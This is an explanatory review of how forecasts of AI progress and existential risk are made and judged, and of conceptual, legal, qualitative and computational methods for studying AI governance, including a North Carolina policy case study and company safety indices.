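Two later waves covered the effects of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters judged a major harmful event driven by AI more likely than not by 2050. Many of the questions were conditional on how fast AI progresses, which partly separates the extra risk of rapid progress from other risks. The tenth wave, reported in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered benefits, including a possible ten-year rise in life expectancy.

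Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. The Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* article scores 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, on what would happen in 2025:

| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
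| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Half of these forecasters expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and that half was no more accurate than the rest. The forecasters as a whole predicted benchmark results well but were much worse at predicting revenue and public opinion. Accurate benchmark forecasts are therefore weak evidence that someone can predict AI's effects on society, and those effects are usually what a government needs to know about.

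### Surveys that nobody can score

The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports what foreign policy experts expected in July 2026 for 2035. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI. Forty-six percent expected a few actors to be able to build the most advanced systems, and 54% expected dozens.

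These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities. Suppose 80 of 100 experts think fragmentation is 60% likely and the other 20 think it is 30% likely. If a survey asks them what they expect, 80% will answer fragmentation, although the average probability across all 100 is only 54%. FRI ran into this problem with an early LEAP question, which asked what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios in 2030. FRI first presented the answers as probabilities and then had to reword its report.

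It will also be hard to tell in 2035 who was right, because "fragmented" could describe almost any arrangement short of a world regulator. The council could have turned the question into a forecast by asking, for example, for the probability that the United States and China will have a binding AI agreement in force on 31 December 2035. The survey is still useful for showing what the people who advise governments believe now, and that they are split almost evenly over how widely advanced AI will spread.

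### Forecasts made by AI systems

AI systems can make forecasts too, but testing them on past events is risky because the answers may be in their training data. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench avoids this by using questions about events that haven't happened yet. In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.131 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, released almost two years later. For comparison, a calibrated forecaster would score about 0.13 by putting every question at either 16% or 84%, and about 0.10 by using 11% and 89%, so the newer model could be more confident without being wrong more often.

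Both models are now old, and newer systems make forecasts alongside people. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows predictions from three of these systems (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch) and from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. It also gives experts' forecasts for six events. The forecasts' different dates complicate comparison. Mantic made its forecasts on 16 June, while the Metaculus figures are from 11 August, so the Metaculus forecasters had eight more weeks of news.

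AI forecasters are cheap enough to run on thousands of questions, which would make their calibration much easier to measure than an expert panel's. They could also answer the same question every day, which would show how each piece of news changed their forecast. But a good record on elections or next month's prices wouldn't show that an AI system can forecast AI's effects decades ahead, just as it didn't show this for the people in FRI's tournament.

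## Estimating the probability of events without precedent

Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can check a forecast of it against past cases. People still estimate the probability that AI will cause it, and they cite these estimates when arguing for strict rules. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on such numbers. They don't object to the forecasts as an academic exercise or as a guide for companies.

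### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a trusted theory or a record of good judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these can justify a probability of extinction from AI.

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar, but that is accurate enough to set a premium. For extinction from AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinctions of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. This differs from the car insurance case only in degree, since no event has a single correct reference class.

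Theory can help researchers estimate the probability of an event that nobody has seen, such as a catastrophic asteroid impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to estimate how often large ones happen. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers have estimated how much computing a human-level system would need by assuming that it needs as much as a human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the system.

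That leaves judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's persuasion tournament produced these probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100:

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | near 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The participants had months to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the participants' written reasons as mostly speculation, such as that AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. They also suggest that the estimates share an upward bias, which averaging would not remove. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting.

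The essay deliberately leaves out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing open models, for instance, would hurt the people and companies who benefit from them. The government would owe them an explanation, and an expert's estimate of a 10% risk would not be enough unless the expert could justify it.

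This principle is attractive, but it doesn't settle who has to justify what. A drug company has to show that a drug is safe before selling it, because the sale exposes other people to a risk. If releasing a powerful model is like selling a drug, the developer owes the public a justification, but if it is more like publishing a book, the government owes the developer a justification for restricting it. Probability estimates can't settle which comparison is right.

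### Detecting overestimates of rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a track record can't show whether a forecaster overestimates very unlikely events. They are responding to the idea that a forecaster who can't explain a number could point to a good track record instead.

Two forecasters, F and G, answer questions whose true probabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities and report them exactly, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is the better forecaster, but the essay estimates that each would need about a hundred million forecasts before there was a 95% chance that F had the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, each would need about a trillion. The essay concludes that this kind of error is "simply empirically undetectable".

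Those figures assume that F and G answer different questions. Luck in the questions then makes their scores vary far more than G's small error does. But people in a forecasting tournament usually answer the same questions, so most of that luck cancels out, as it does when two AI models take the same test. Narayanan and Kapoor did not calculate this case, and the figures that follow are new.

F and G give the same answer, and get the same score, on every question with a true probability above 1%. On a question with a true probability p below 1%, F's logarithmic score is better by about 0.01 − p if the event doesn't happen and worse by ln(0.01/p) if it does. F's expected advantage on that question is therefore approximately

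(0.01 − p) − p × ln(0.01/p)

This averages 0.0025 over all values of p from 0 to 1%. Only one question in a hundred has a probability that low, so F's average advantage over all questions is 0.000025.

The variance of the advantage comes almost entirely from the few unlikely events that do happen. It is approximately the average of p × (ln(0.01/p))² over the same range, again divided by a hundred. This also comes to 0.000025, which makes the standard deviation 0.005. For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, the average advantage has to be 1.645 standard errors above zero:

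number of questions = (1.645 × 0.005 / 0.000025)² ≈ 108,000

About 1,080 of these questions would have a true probability below 1%, and only about five of those events would happen. With so few events, the bell curve behind the 1.645 is a rough approximation, and a more careful calculation gives about 140,000 questions. For the Brier score, F's average advantage is 0.00000033 and the standard deviation is 0.000058, so the bell-curve approximation gives about 81,000 questions.

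| Scoring rule | Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | about 100 million | about 100,000 |
| Brier | about 1 trillion | about 100,000 |

A tester could do even better by using only the questions to which G answers 1%, since the others can't separate the two. Between 1,000 and 1,400 of those would be enough. Larger errors are even easier to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real probability is one in a million, and none happens. If 1% had been right, the chance of seeing no events would have been only about 5%.

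Overestimates of rare events are therefore detectable in principle, but the test is demanding. Real forecasters don't know the true probabilities, so their other errors would add noise. The persuasion tournament's 172 questions were far too few, though AI forecasters could answer thousands. The number of questions needed also rises quickly as the probabilities fall. If G never went below 0.1%, the test would need about 10 million questions, of which about 10,000 would have a true probability below 0.1%.

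The more serious problem is that even a perfect score on such a test would show skill only at predicting events like coups or bank failures, not extinction from AI. Adding more questions doesn't solve this, because it is the reference-class problem again. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can verify a forecaster's skill at predicting extinction, but that is because extinction is unlike any other event, not because scoring rules can't detect overestimates.

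They also argue that the logarithmic score's unlimited penalty for a wrong forecast of 0% pushes forecasters towards high numbers. In a footnote, they explain more accurately that an uncertain forecaster does best by reporting the mean of the plausible values. If 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% seem equally plausible, the mean is about 3.4%, although the middle value is only 0.1%. The mean is the right number for calculating expected harm, even though it looks inflated.

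### Better methods

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 66 sources on threats such as pandemics, asteroids and nuclear war. In 45% of them, including every source on AI, the numbers came at least partly from somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model or data.

They gave ten methods informal ratings for rigour, handling of uncertainty, usefulness and accessibility, meaning how easily a small research group could use them. Five of the ten were:

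| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Usefulness | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | Low | High |
| Survey of experts | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Structured expert elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Bayesian network | High/medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Adapting a large existing model, such as a climate model | High | High | High | Very low |

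A clear method can still produce an unreliable estimate. Two of the sources used the same simple model to estimate the chance that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues also considered giving more weight to experts who do well on test questions, but judged this unsuitable for existential risk because nobody can test an expert's skill at predicting unprecedented events.

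Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), pointed out that the most rigorous and useful methods were also the hardest to use. GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020) summarises his reply, which concludes that good risk analysis has no shortcuts. Baum also objected that most of the sources had estimated only part of the risk. The full calculation is

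P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(the event is severe enough)

Suppose a nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening this century and a 5% chance of destroying civilisation if it does. The existential risk from nuclear war is then 0.5%, and reporting 10% would overstate it twentyfold. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, since people could lose control of a system without going extinct.

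In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted Baum's trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but replied that researchers could easily improve on both. Their original review supports this, because many researchers had not explained their reasoning or said how uncertain they were, although doing so takes little extra work. Beard and colleagues blamed concern for reputation, since admitting uncertainty may make an expert seem less credible and explaining the reasoning makes mistakes easier to find. The trade-off applies mainly to people who already use their chosen method well. However, even a well-run elicitation can't supply evidence that the experts don't have.

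### Why 22 people still disagreed

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people to work through their disagreement about AI. The extra effort did little to bring their views closer. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts whom staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts.

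Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to arguments they heard during the project. Lack of effort or understanding doesn't seem to explain why the forecasts moved so little, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and both groups could summarise the other's arguments well.

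Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But their median estimates of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

The groups disagreed partly because they started from different precedents. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that many large mammals went extinct when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on most continents. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that no reference class fits extinction from AI, and each group chose one that supported its own view. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics doubted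 were very useful for predicting the future.

The groups would also respond to different evidence. The sceptics wanted real demonstrations, such as new lethal technologies or AI seeking power in harmful ways. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research. Near-term economic effects and many advances in AI capabilities would have changed few minds, though people often argue about them. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could be groupthink or a sensible way to learn from well-informed people.

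There were few participants, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed, so the gap of more than a hundredfold doesn't represent the range of expert opinion. But its persistence supports the claim that little existing evidence can change people's estimates. The project also produced a list of observations that would worry even the sceptics, and a government can use this list without deciding which group is right.

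### Deciding without a number

Forecasters have replied that giving probabilities is still better than avoiding them, partly because verbal ratings such as "very unlikely" are ambiguous. Numbers reduce this problem but don't remove it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. The experts could at least see from the number that they disagreed with her, whereas they might have thought they agreed if she had only called the risk "low".

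Stating probabilities as numbers can also reveal contradictions. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid at 1%. They also say that after such an attack they would raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These answers can't all be right, because the attack scenario alone contributes 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000, which is ten times their original estimate. Asking about such precursors helps policymakers see which warning signs to watch for, and forecasters argue that this is more useful than the overall probability.

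Another reply is that people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader asks in a comment below their essay how they can know this if the risk is so uncertain. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) says that it describes what they see as the "median outcome", without trying to quantify probabilities. Calling an outcome the median is a claim about probability, since it implies that worse outcomes are about as likely as better ones.

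A policymaker can make the implied judgement explicit by calculating the probability at which a rule would be worth its cost:

break-even probability = cost of the rule / (share of the risk it removes × value of avoiding the catastrophe)

Suppose a rule would cost $100 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that the government would pay $100 trillion to avoid. The break-even probability of the catastrophe is 1%. In the persuasion tournament, the AI experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, so the rule would be worth its cost by the experts' estimate but not by the superforecasters'. If the rule cost $10 billion, the break-even probability would be 0.1%, and it would be worth its cost by either estimate. Governments can therefore tolerate very unreliable probabilities when a rule is cheap, but not when it is expensive. GCRI similarly argues that quantifying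 a risk matters only when it could change a decision. If an action reduces a risk and has no downside, the size of the risk is irrelevant.

The calculation doesn't answer the argument about legitimacy, because a government might accept that a rule passes the test and still think it wrong to impose large costs on people based on a number that nobody can explain to them. The break-even formula also requires an estimate of how much of the risk the rule removes, which a single probability of doom doesn't provide.

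According to a summary by the Austin ML Journal Club (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor still hold that AI risk probabilities have no foundation comparable to an insurer's accident data. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they contrast resilience, meaning policies that help society adapt to effects nobody foresaw, with "the false comfort of prediction". The Knight First Amendment Institute paper also makes reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. The institute's newer essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, sets out the drawbacks of drastic intervention and examines why governments have been slow to invest in resilience.

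Much of this programme would also make sense to people who trust the probabilities. The main disagreement is about expensive restrictions, because policies that help even if the risk is negligible may not be enough if the risk is high.

### Probability and confidence

"50%" can be the result of a careful study showing that an election is tied, or the guess of someone who knows nothing about the candidates. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish the probability that a statement is true from an analyst's confidence in having a sound basis for that probability. They divide confidence into three parts:

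- Reliability of evidence: how much the estimate depends on evidence about this case, as opposed to what the analyst assumed beforehand.
- Range of reasonable opinion: how widely sensible people's estimates vary.
- Responsiveness to new information: how much the estimate would probably change if analysts spent more time and money on it.

In 2007, American analysts were virtually certain that a reactor in Syria was part of a weapons programme, but could not find the programme's other parts. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told President Bush that they therefore had low confidence in the judgement, and Bush decided not to attack. The reactor was also years away from producing weapons-grade material, so there was time to learn more. In 2011, President Obama's advisers gave estimates as far apart as 60% and 95% for the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan.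 Obama ordered a raid, although the evidence was weaker than in the Syrian case. Analysts had run out of practical ways to improve it, and bin Laden might have left if they had waited.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite this work and conclude that forecasts of extinction from AI do badly on the first two parts, evidence and range of opinion, but they don't discuss the third. The 22 participants expected events before 2030 to do little to narrow the gap between them. If the participants are right, waiting until 2030 will provide little relevant information, which weakens the case for delaying a decision until the evidence improves. Research designed to produce better evidence might make waiting more informative.

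Officials seem able to use these distinctions. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security professionals scenarios such as a hostage rescue, randomly varying the probability that the hostages were there and each of the three parts of confidence. Each part separately affected how the professionals judged the decision. The researchers warn that such experiments can't show how large the effects would be in real decisions. Understanding uncertainty also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think*, Friedman analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials and found them overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance.

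*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes measuring ignorance separately. For example, you might have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six must then have a star, and Lohn calls this 1/6 the "belief" in a star. Up to four sides could have one, so the "plausibility" is 4/6. If you used only the sides you had seen, you would put the probability at 1/3.

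The same approach offers a possible interpretation of the 22 participants' disagreement. Lohn shows that the groups' starting probabilities are mathematically compatible with equally strong evidence for a catastrophe:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Unknown | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

On these figures, the groups disagree only about how much evidence there is against a catastrophe and how much remains unknown. But nobody asked the participants for such figures, and the probabilities depend on how Lohn treats the unknown part. He ignores it and divides the evidence for a catastrophe by the total evidence for and against. If the unknown part were split equally between the two outcomes, the sceptics' probability would be 25% and the concerned group's 50%.

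Combining experts' answers causes a similar problem. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32% if the rest of each answer is ignorance, but only 3% or 4%, depending on the formula, if the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe. Lohn calls the variety of methods and results an important shortcoming. Whatever the formula, a policymaker who hears a probability of catastrophe can also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

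## What conceptual and qualitative research contributes

The 22 people who could not agree about extinction from AI had started from different precedents. More data would not have settled which precedent was relevant, because that is a conceptual question. Conceptual research, legal analysis and case studies each have their own standards, and readers can check whether a study meets them.

### Deciding what to count

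The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that people who manage AI risk have no good way to compare the places where they could intervene, such as data, models, applications and policies, and so rely on a narrow set of methods and experts. Suppose an AI system leads a welfare agency to refuse benefits to people who qualify. If officials think of the model as the source of the risk, they will probably pay for more accuracy tests. Those tests would not show that claimants have nowhere to report a mistake, which officials may notice if they think about how the agency uses the model.

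Concepts also make comparison possible. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) calls for a taxonomy of AI regulation that would give different countries a common vocabulary and remain usable after changes of government. Without one, a researcher counting "AI rules" may add voluntary guidance to binding statutes, producing a total as uninformative as the earlier count of 1,000 state bills.

A good definition lets two careful readers classify cases the same way, and it excludes some cases. *Between Niti and Nyaya*, a study of North Carolina's AI policy, defines a pattern called "visibility-first governance". A state fits the pattern if rules that let officials see which AI systems they run are in force, but rules that would let affected people challenge decisions are advisory, proposed, missing or binding only inside agencies. A state would stop fitting the pattern if its legislature created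 a right to challenge such decisions.

Borderline cases show where a definition is weak. Colorado's 2026 AI law gives consumers notice, correction and human review, but only the attorney general can enforce it, so it is unclear whether these count as rights a person can invoke. One study places them on a range between an agency's internal duty and a right to sue, which seems more useful than the two-way distinction it started with.

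Conceptual researchers also have to answer objections. An obvious one is that people in North Carolina who are refused public assistance can already appeal, through a county hearing, a state hearing and then the courts. The researchers reply that claimants who don't know AI was involved have little reason to question its role, and they limit their claim to the protections that AI rules add to existing law. This is a fair answer, but only measurement could show how many claimants the ordinary appeal already helps.

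### Reading what a rule requires

Under North Carolina's framework for state agencies, an agency using AI "shall provide notice to those who may be impacted by its use". A researcher who searched for the word "notice" would record this as a protection. But the framework also says it creates no enforceable right, so a person who never receives notice can't use the framework to demand it.

Keyword searches can also mislead about whom a bill holds responsible. House Bill 934, which is still in committee, would make professionals solely responsible to their clients for errors they make with AI, and would shield the developers. Someone counting passages about liability might read the bill as tightening the rules on AI, although it would loosen them for developers.

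Legal analysts read the whole document, including its definitions and exceptions, and record whether it is in force on a stated date. That status can change while the text stays the same. The North Carolina researchers recorded the status as of 8 September 2026, two months after they coded the texts. Requirements can also disappear quickly. A 2024 federal memorandum required American agencies to notify people about AI and let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements but kept inventories, appeals and human oversight.

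Showing that a rule does not exist is harder. The researchers found nothing in force that gives people an AI-specific right to challenge a decision by the state, but they searched only their own collection of documents. They name a bill and a budget act outside it that might change this finding. One counterexample would refute it, so a sceptical lawyer could test it with fairly little effort.

Legal analysis can't show whether anyone obeys a rule. Investigators had to check employers one by one to find out whether they were complying with New York City's law on hiring tools.

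### Tracing a decision in North Carolina

The researchers interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, which advises the state. They chose them from public membership records to cover all four subcommittees. They spoke to each member for 30 to 45 minutes, five before the state released its AI plan in July 2026 and four afterwards. The researchers wanted detailed knowledge of one process, and a few well-placed people can be enough for that, though nine are far too few to estimate what share of officials hold some view.

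The interviews helped explain why protections for the public came last. The governor could order agencies to list their AI systems, and existing offices could do the work, but a complaints process with real authority needed new staff and, for some remedies, a vote in the legislature. One member said that the strategic roadmap contained recommendations while the budget contained mandates, and that some commitments had been paced to fit what overstretched staff could handle.

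Triangulation means checking a claim against sources that could be wrong for different reasons. The plan also mentions tight funding, but the council wrote it, so its agreement with council members is weak support. Reports from other states are more independent. Vermont's task force recorded that it had too little time to work out which AI applications agencies should use. This suggests that such limits are common, but not that they explain North Carolina's choices.

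To test an explanation of a single decision, researchers can use process tracing. They list rival explanations, work out what evidence each would have left in minutes, drafts, budgets and people's memories, and look for evidence that fits one explanation much better than the others. Bayes' rule shows why the comparison matters:

odds of A over B afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)

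One explanation is that officials lacked the capacity to do more, and another is that they mainly wanted to look active. Suppose an official would blame short staffing with 90% probability under the first explanation and 60% under the second, since few people admit to empty gestures. Hearing that excuse multiplies the odds of the first explanation by only 1.5. Now suppose a researcher finds a budget request for complaints staff that the legislature had refused. If the chance of finding one is 30% under the first explanation and 3% under the second, the odds rise tenfold. (All four probabilities are invented.) One such document may therefore be stronger evidence than nine interviews that repeat the same excuse.

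The study has little evidence of the stronger kind. One member described industry as "begging for guardrails", while another warned that large AI companies have "enormous influence". The study concludes that limited capacity and symbolic politics could both be factors.

The researchers published predictions that later events can test. If the state is following a planned sequence, the feedback system due in December 2026 should specify which office receives concerns and what that office can do. If the state is putting off the hard part, officials will restate old commitments instead. The researchers also describe a risk they call "legitimacy before protection", in which officials point to the plan and its public dashboards as proof that people are already safe. These predictions are a strength, but they may not distinguish putting off the hard part from legitimacy before protection, because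 an official could restate a promise and praise the dashboards in the same speech.

The study has other weaknesses. The researchers interviewed different people before and after the plan came out, so differences between the interviews could come from the people rather than the plan. They recognise this and draw conclusions only about the council as a whole. They didn't interview any residents who live with the state's AI systems. They read 31 documents on North Carolina but only one from each of the other 18 states, which is too few for a fair comparison. When 77 labels assigned by an AI model didn't fit the researchers' framework, they found a place in it for every one, so the documents were unlikely to show that the framework was wrong.

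### When researchers study their own influence

*Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) examines how research reaches officials. It concludes that influence depends on building relationships, and that "translating" findings into simpler language for policymakers, as academics are often urged to do, is not enough. The study looked at two bodies that bring academics and policymakers together: a consortium run by NIST for the US AI Safety Institute, and the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, a network of scholars, practitioners and government leaders.

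Two cases are enough to show that simple translation can fall short, but not how often relationships work or how much difference they make. The research may also lack independence, because three of the four researchers work at the Data & Society Research Institute, and the network works closely with the institute's policy team, according to the institute's *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative* page. Insiders notice things that outsiders miss, but they also have a reason to conclude that their approach works. Interviews by outsiders, especially with members who had left disappointed, would make the conclusion more convincing.

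A rival explanation is that politics decides which research gets used, regardless of researchers' relationships with officials. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* reports that in March 2025 NIST told partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. Good relationships with NIST's staff would have done little to prevent that.

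Interviewing people before and after they take part in a programme makes it easier to see what changed. Guillot-Wright and Oliver did this in an ethnography of a programme, unrelated to AI, that connects researchers with legislators. They also observed the programme, so they did not have to rely entirely on participants' memories.

### Turning words into scores

Researchers who want to compare hundreds of documents usually code them. They write a rubric that defines each category and explains how to treat hard cases, and coders apply it to every passage. If two coders often disagree, the rubric is too vague or the coders need more training.

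The percentage of matching answers is a poor measure of agreement, because coders can match by luck. Suppose two coders read 100 provisions and record whether each gives people an enforceable right:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 10 | 5 |
| Coder A: no | 5 | 80 |

They agree on 90 of the 100. But each coder says "no" 85% of the time, so two people answering at random at those rates would agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders achieve:

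κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If half the provisions had created rights, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

In the North Carolina study, an AI model (GPT-5.4) coded all 49 documents, and two researchers checked it by making 100 yes-or-no decisions themselves. They matched the model on 97%, with a kappa of 0.81. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 84% agreement, because one of the two answers was correct roughly nine times in ten. The kappa therefore depends heavily on the few decisions with the less common answer. If the decisions were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to 1.

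Even a high kappa doesn't show that the categories are the right ones. The North Carolina researchers warn that a count of passages about harm could rank an advisory report above a bill that creates a remedy, because the report has more such passages. They based their claims about legal force on their own reading rather than on such counts.

### Scoring policy texts by computer

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that scores AI policies on five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Its rubrics divide these goals into 31 items. The tool splits each document into overlapping 200-word passages and uses a language model to turn every passage and every item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Each item gets the score of the passage most similar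 to it, and the tool then combines the item scores using weights. Under safety and security, for example, testing has a weight of 25% and whistleblower protection 10%.

These scores show only what a policy is about. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can't tell whether a provision promotes, restricts or exempts something, so a clause freeing developers from safety tests could score as highly as one requiring them.

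Their main finding is that AI policies pursue several goals at once, since most scores fall between 40 and 65 out of 100. This is plausible, but the researchers note that language models of this type tend to produce middling similarity scores anyway. They could check by scoring laws unrelated to AI, such as fishing rules. If those also scored 40, a score of 45 would mean very little. The 20 policies they had picked as examples of safety and security scored slightly higher on national security (54.7) than on safety (53.3). The researchers take this as real overlap between the goals, but it could also mean that the rubrics don't separate them, since both cover cybersecurity.

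General-purpose chatbots given the same rubrics disagreed widely. For the AI provisions of an American defence bill, the tool gave a national security score of 60, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave 71 and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 39. The comparison used only one prompt, so better instructions might have narrowed the gap. Still, analysts should not put much trust in a score from a single chatbot.

The choice of documents also affects the results. The researchers also tested their tool on 883 documents from AGORA, an archive of AI policies. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which runs AGORA, says the archive leaves out general laws, such as civil rights law, and skews towards the United States. A count based on AGORA would therefore make protection against biased hiring software look weaker than it is. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which used language models to classify about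 1,000 AGORA documents, warns that the models tend to overstate coverage of a topic when a text uses governance language.

Computers are better at questions that can be answered from the wording alone. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit et al., 2026) used them to study how language is copied from one AI bill to another. People would take far too long to find copied text in more than 1,800 bills, and recognizing that two bills share a passage doesn't require judging its legal force.

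### Weights in company rankings

Many indices turn judgements about companies into a single score. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good disclosure, which makes the scoring easier to check than a general impression of openness.

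Each indicator is worth one point out of 100, so a topic's weight depends on how many indicators it has. A company that disclosed everything about how it acquires data would gain 12 points, while one that disclosed everything about accountability, such as protection for whistleblowers, would gain three. Weighting the two topics equally would erase that difference. Neither weighting is wrong, but a reader who sees only the total will not know that the weighting was a choice.

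The average score on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of this decline is real, since companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. But the index's 2025 page says that the team also made several indicators stricter and added companies it had never scored. Two of these, xAI and Midjourney, came last with 14 points each. The earlier rise from 37 to 58 is also hard to interpret, because in 2024 the team began asking companies for reports, and many of them used the reports to publish information for the first time. To separate real change from changes in method, the team could score the same companies in both years on only the unchanged indicators.

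The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has experts grade nine companies in six areas and converts the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. Anthropic came first, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's grade was at least as good as OpenAI's in every area, and OpenAI's was at least as good as Google DeepMind's, so no weighting of the areas could reverse their order.

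Meta's fourth place is less secure. Here are its grades next to those of a company ranked below it:

| Area | Meta | Lower-ranked company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ (1.3) | F (0) |
| Current harms | D− (0.7) | C− (1.7) |
| Safety frameworks | C− (1.7) | D− (0.7) |
| Existential safety | F (0) | F (0) |
| Governance and accountability | D+ (1.3) | D− (0.7) |
| Information sharing | D+ (1.3) | D (1.0) |
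| **Average with equal weights** | **1.05** | **0.68** |
| **Average with half the weight on current harms** | **0.91** | **1.09** |

The lower-ranked company overtakes Meta once current harms count for more than about 39% of the total. At 50%, a second company also passes Meta, which drops to sixth, its rank in the previous edition according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A buyer who cares mostly about harm to today's users could reasonably choose such weights.

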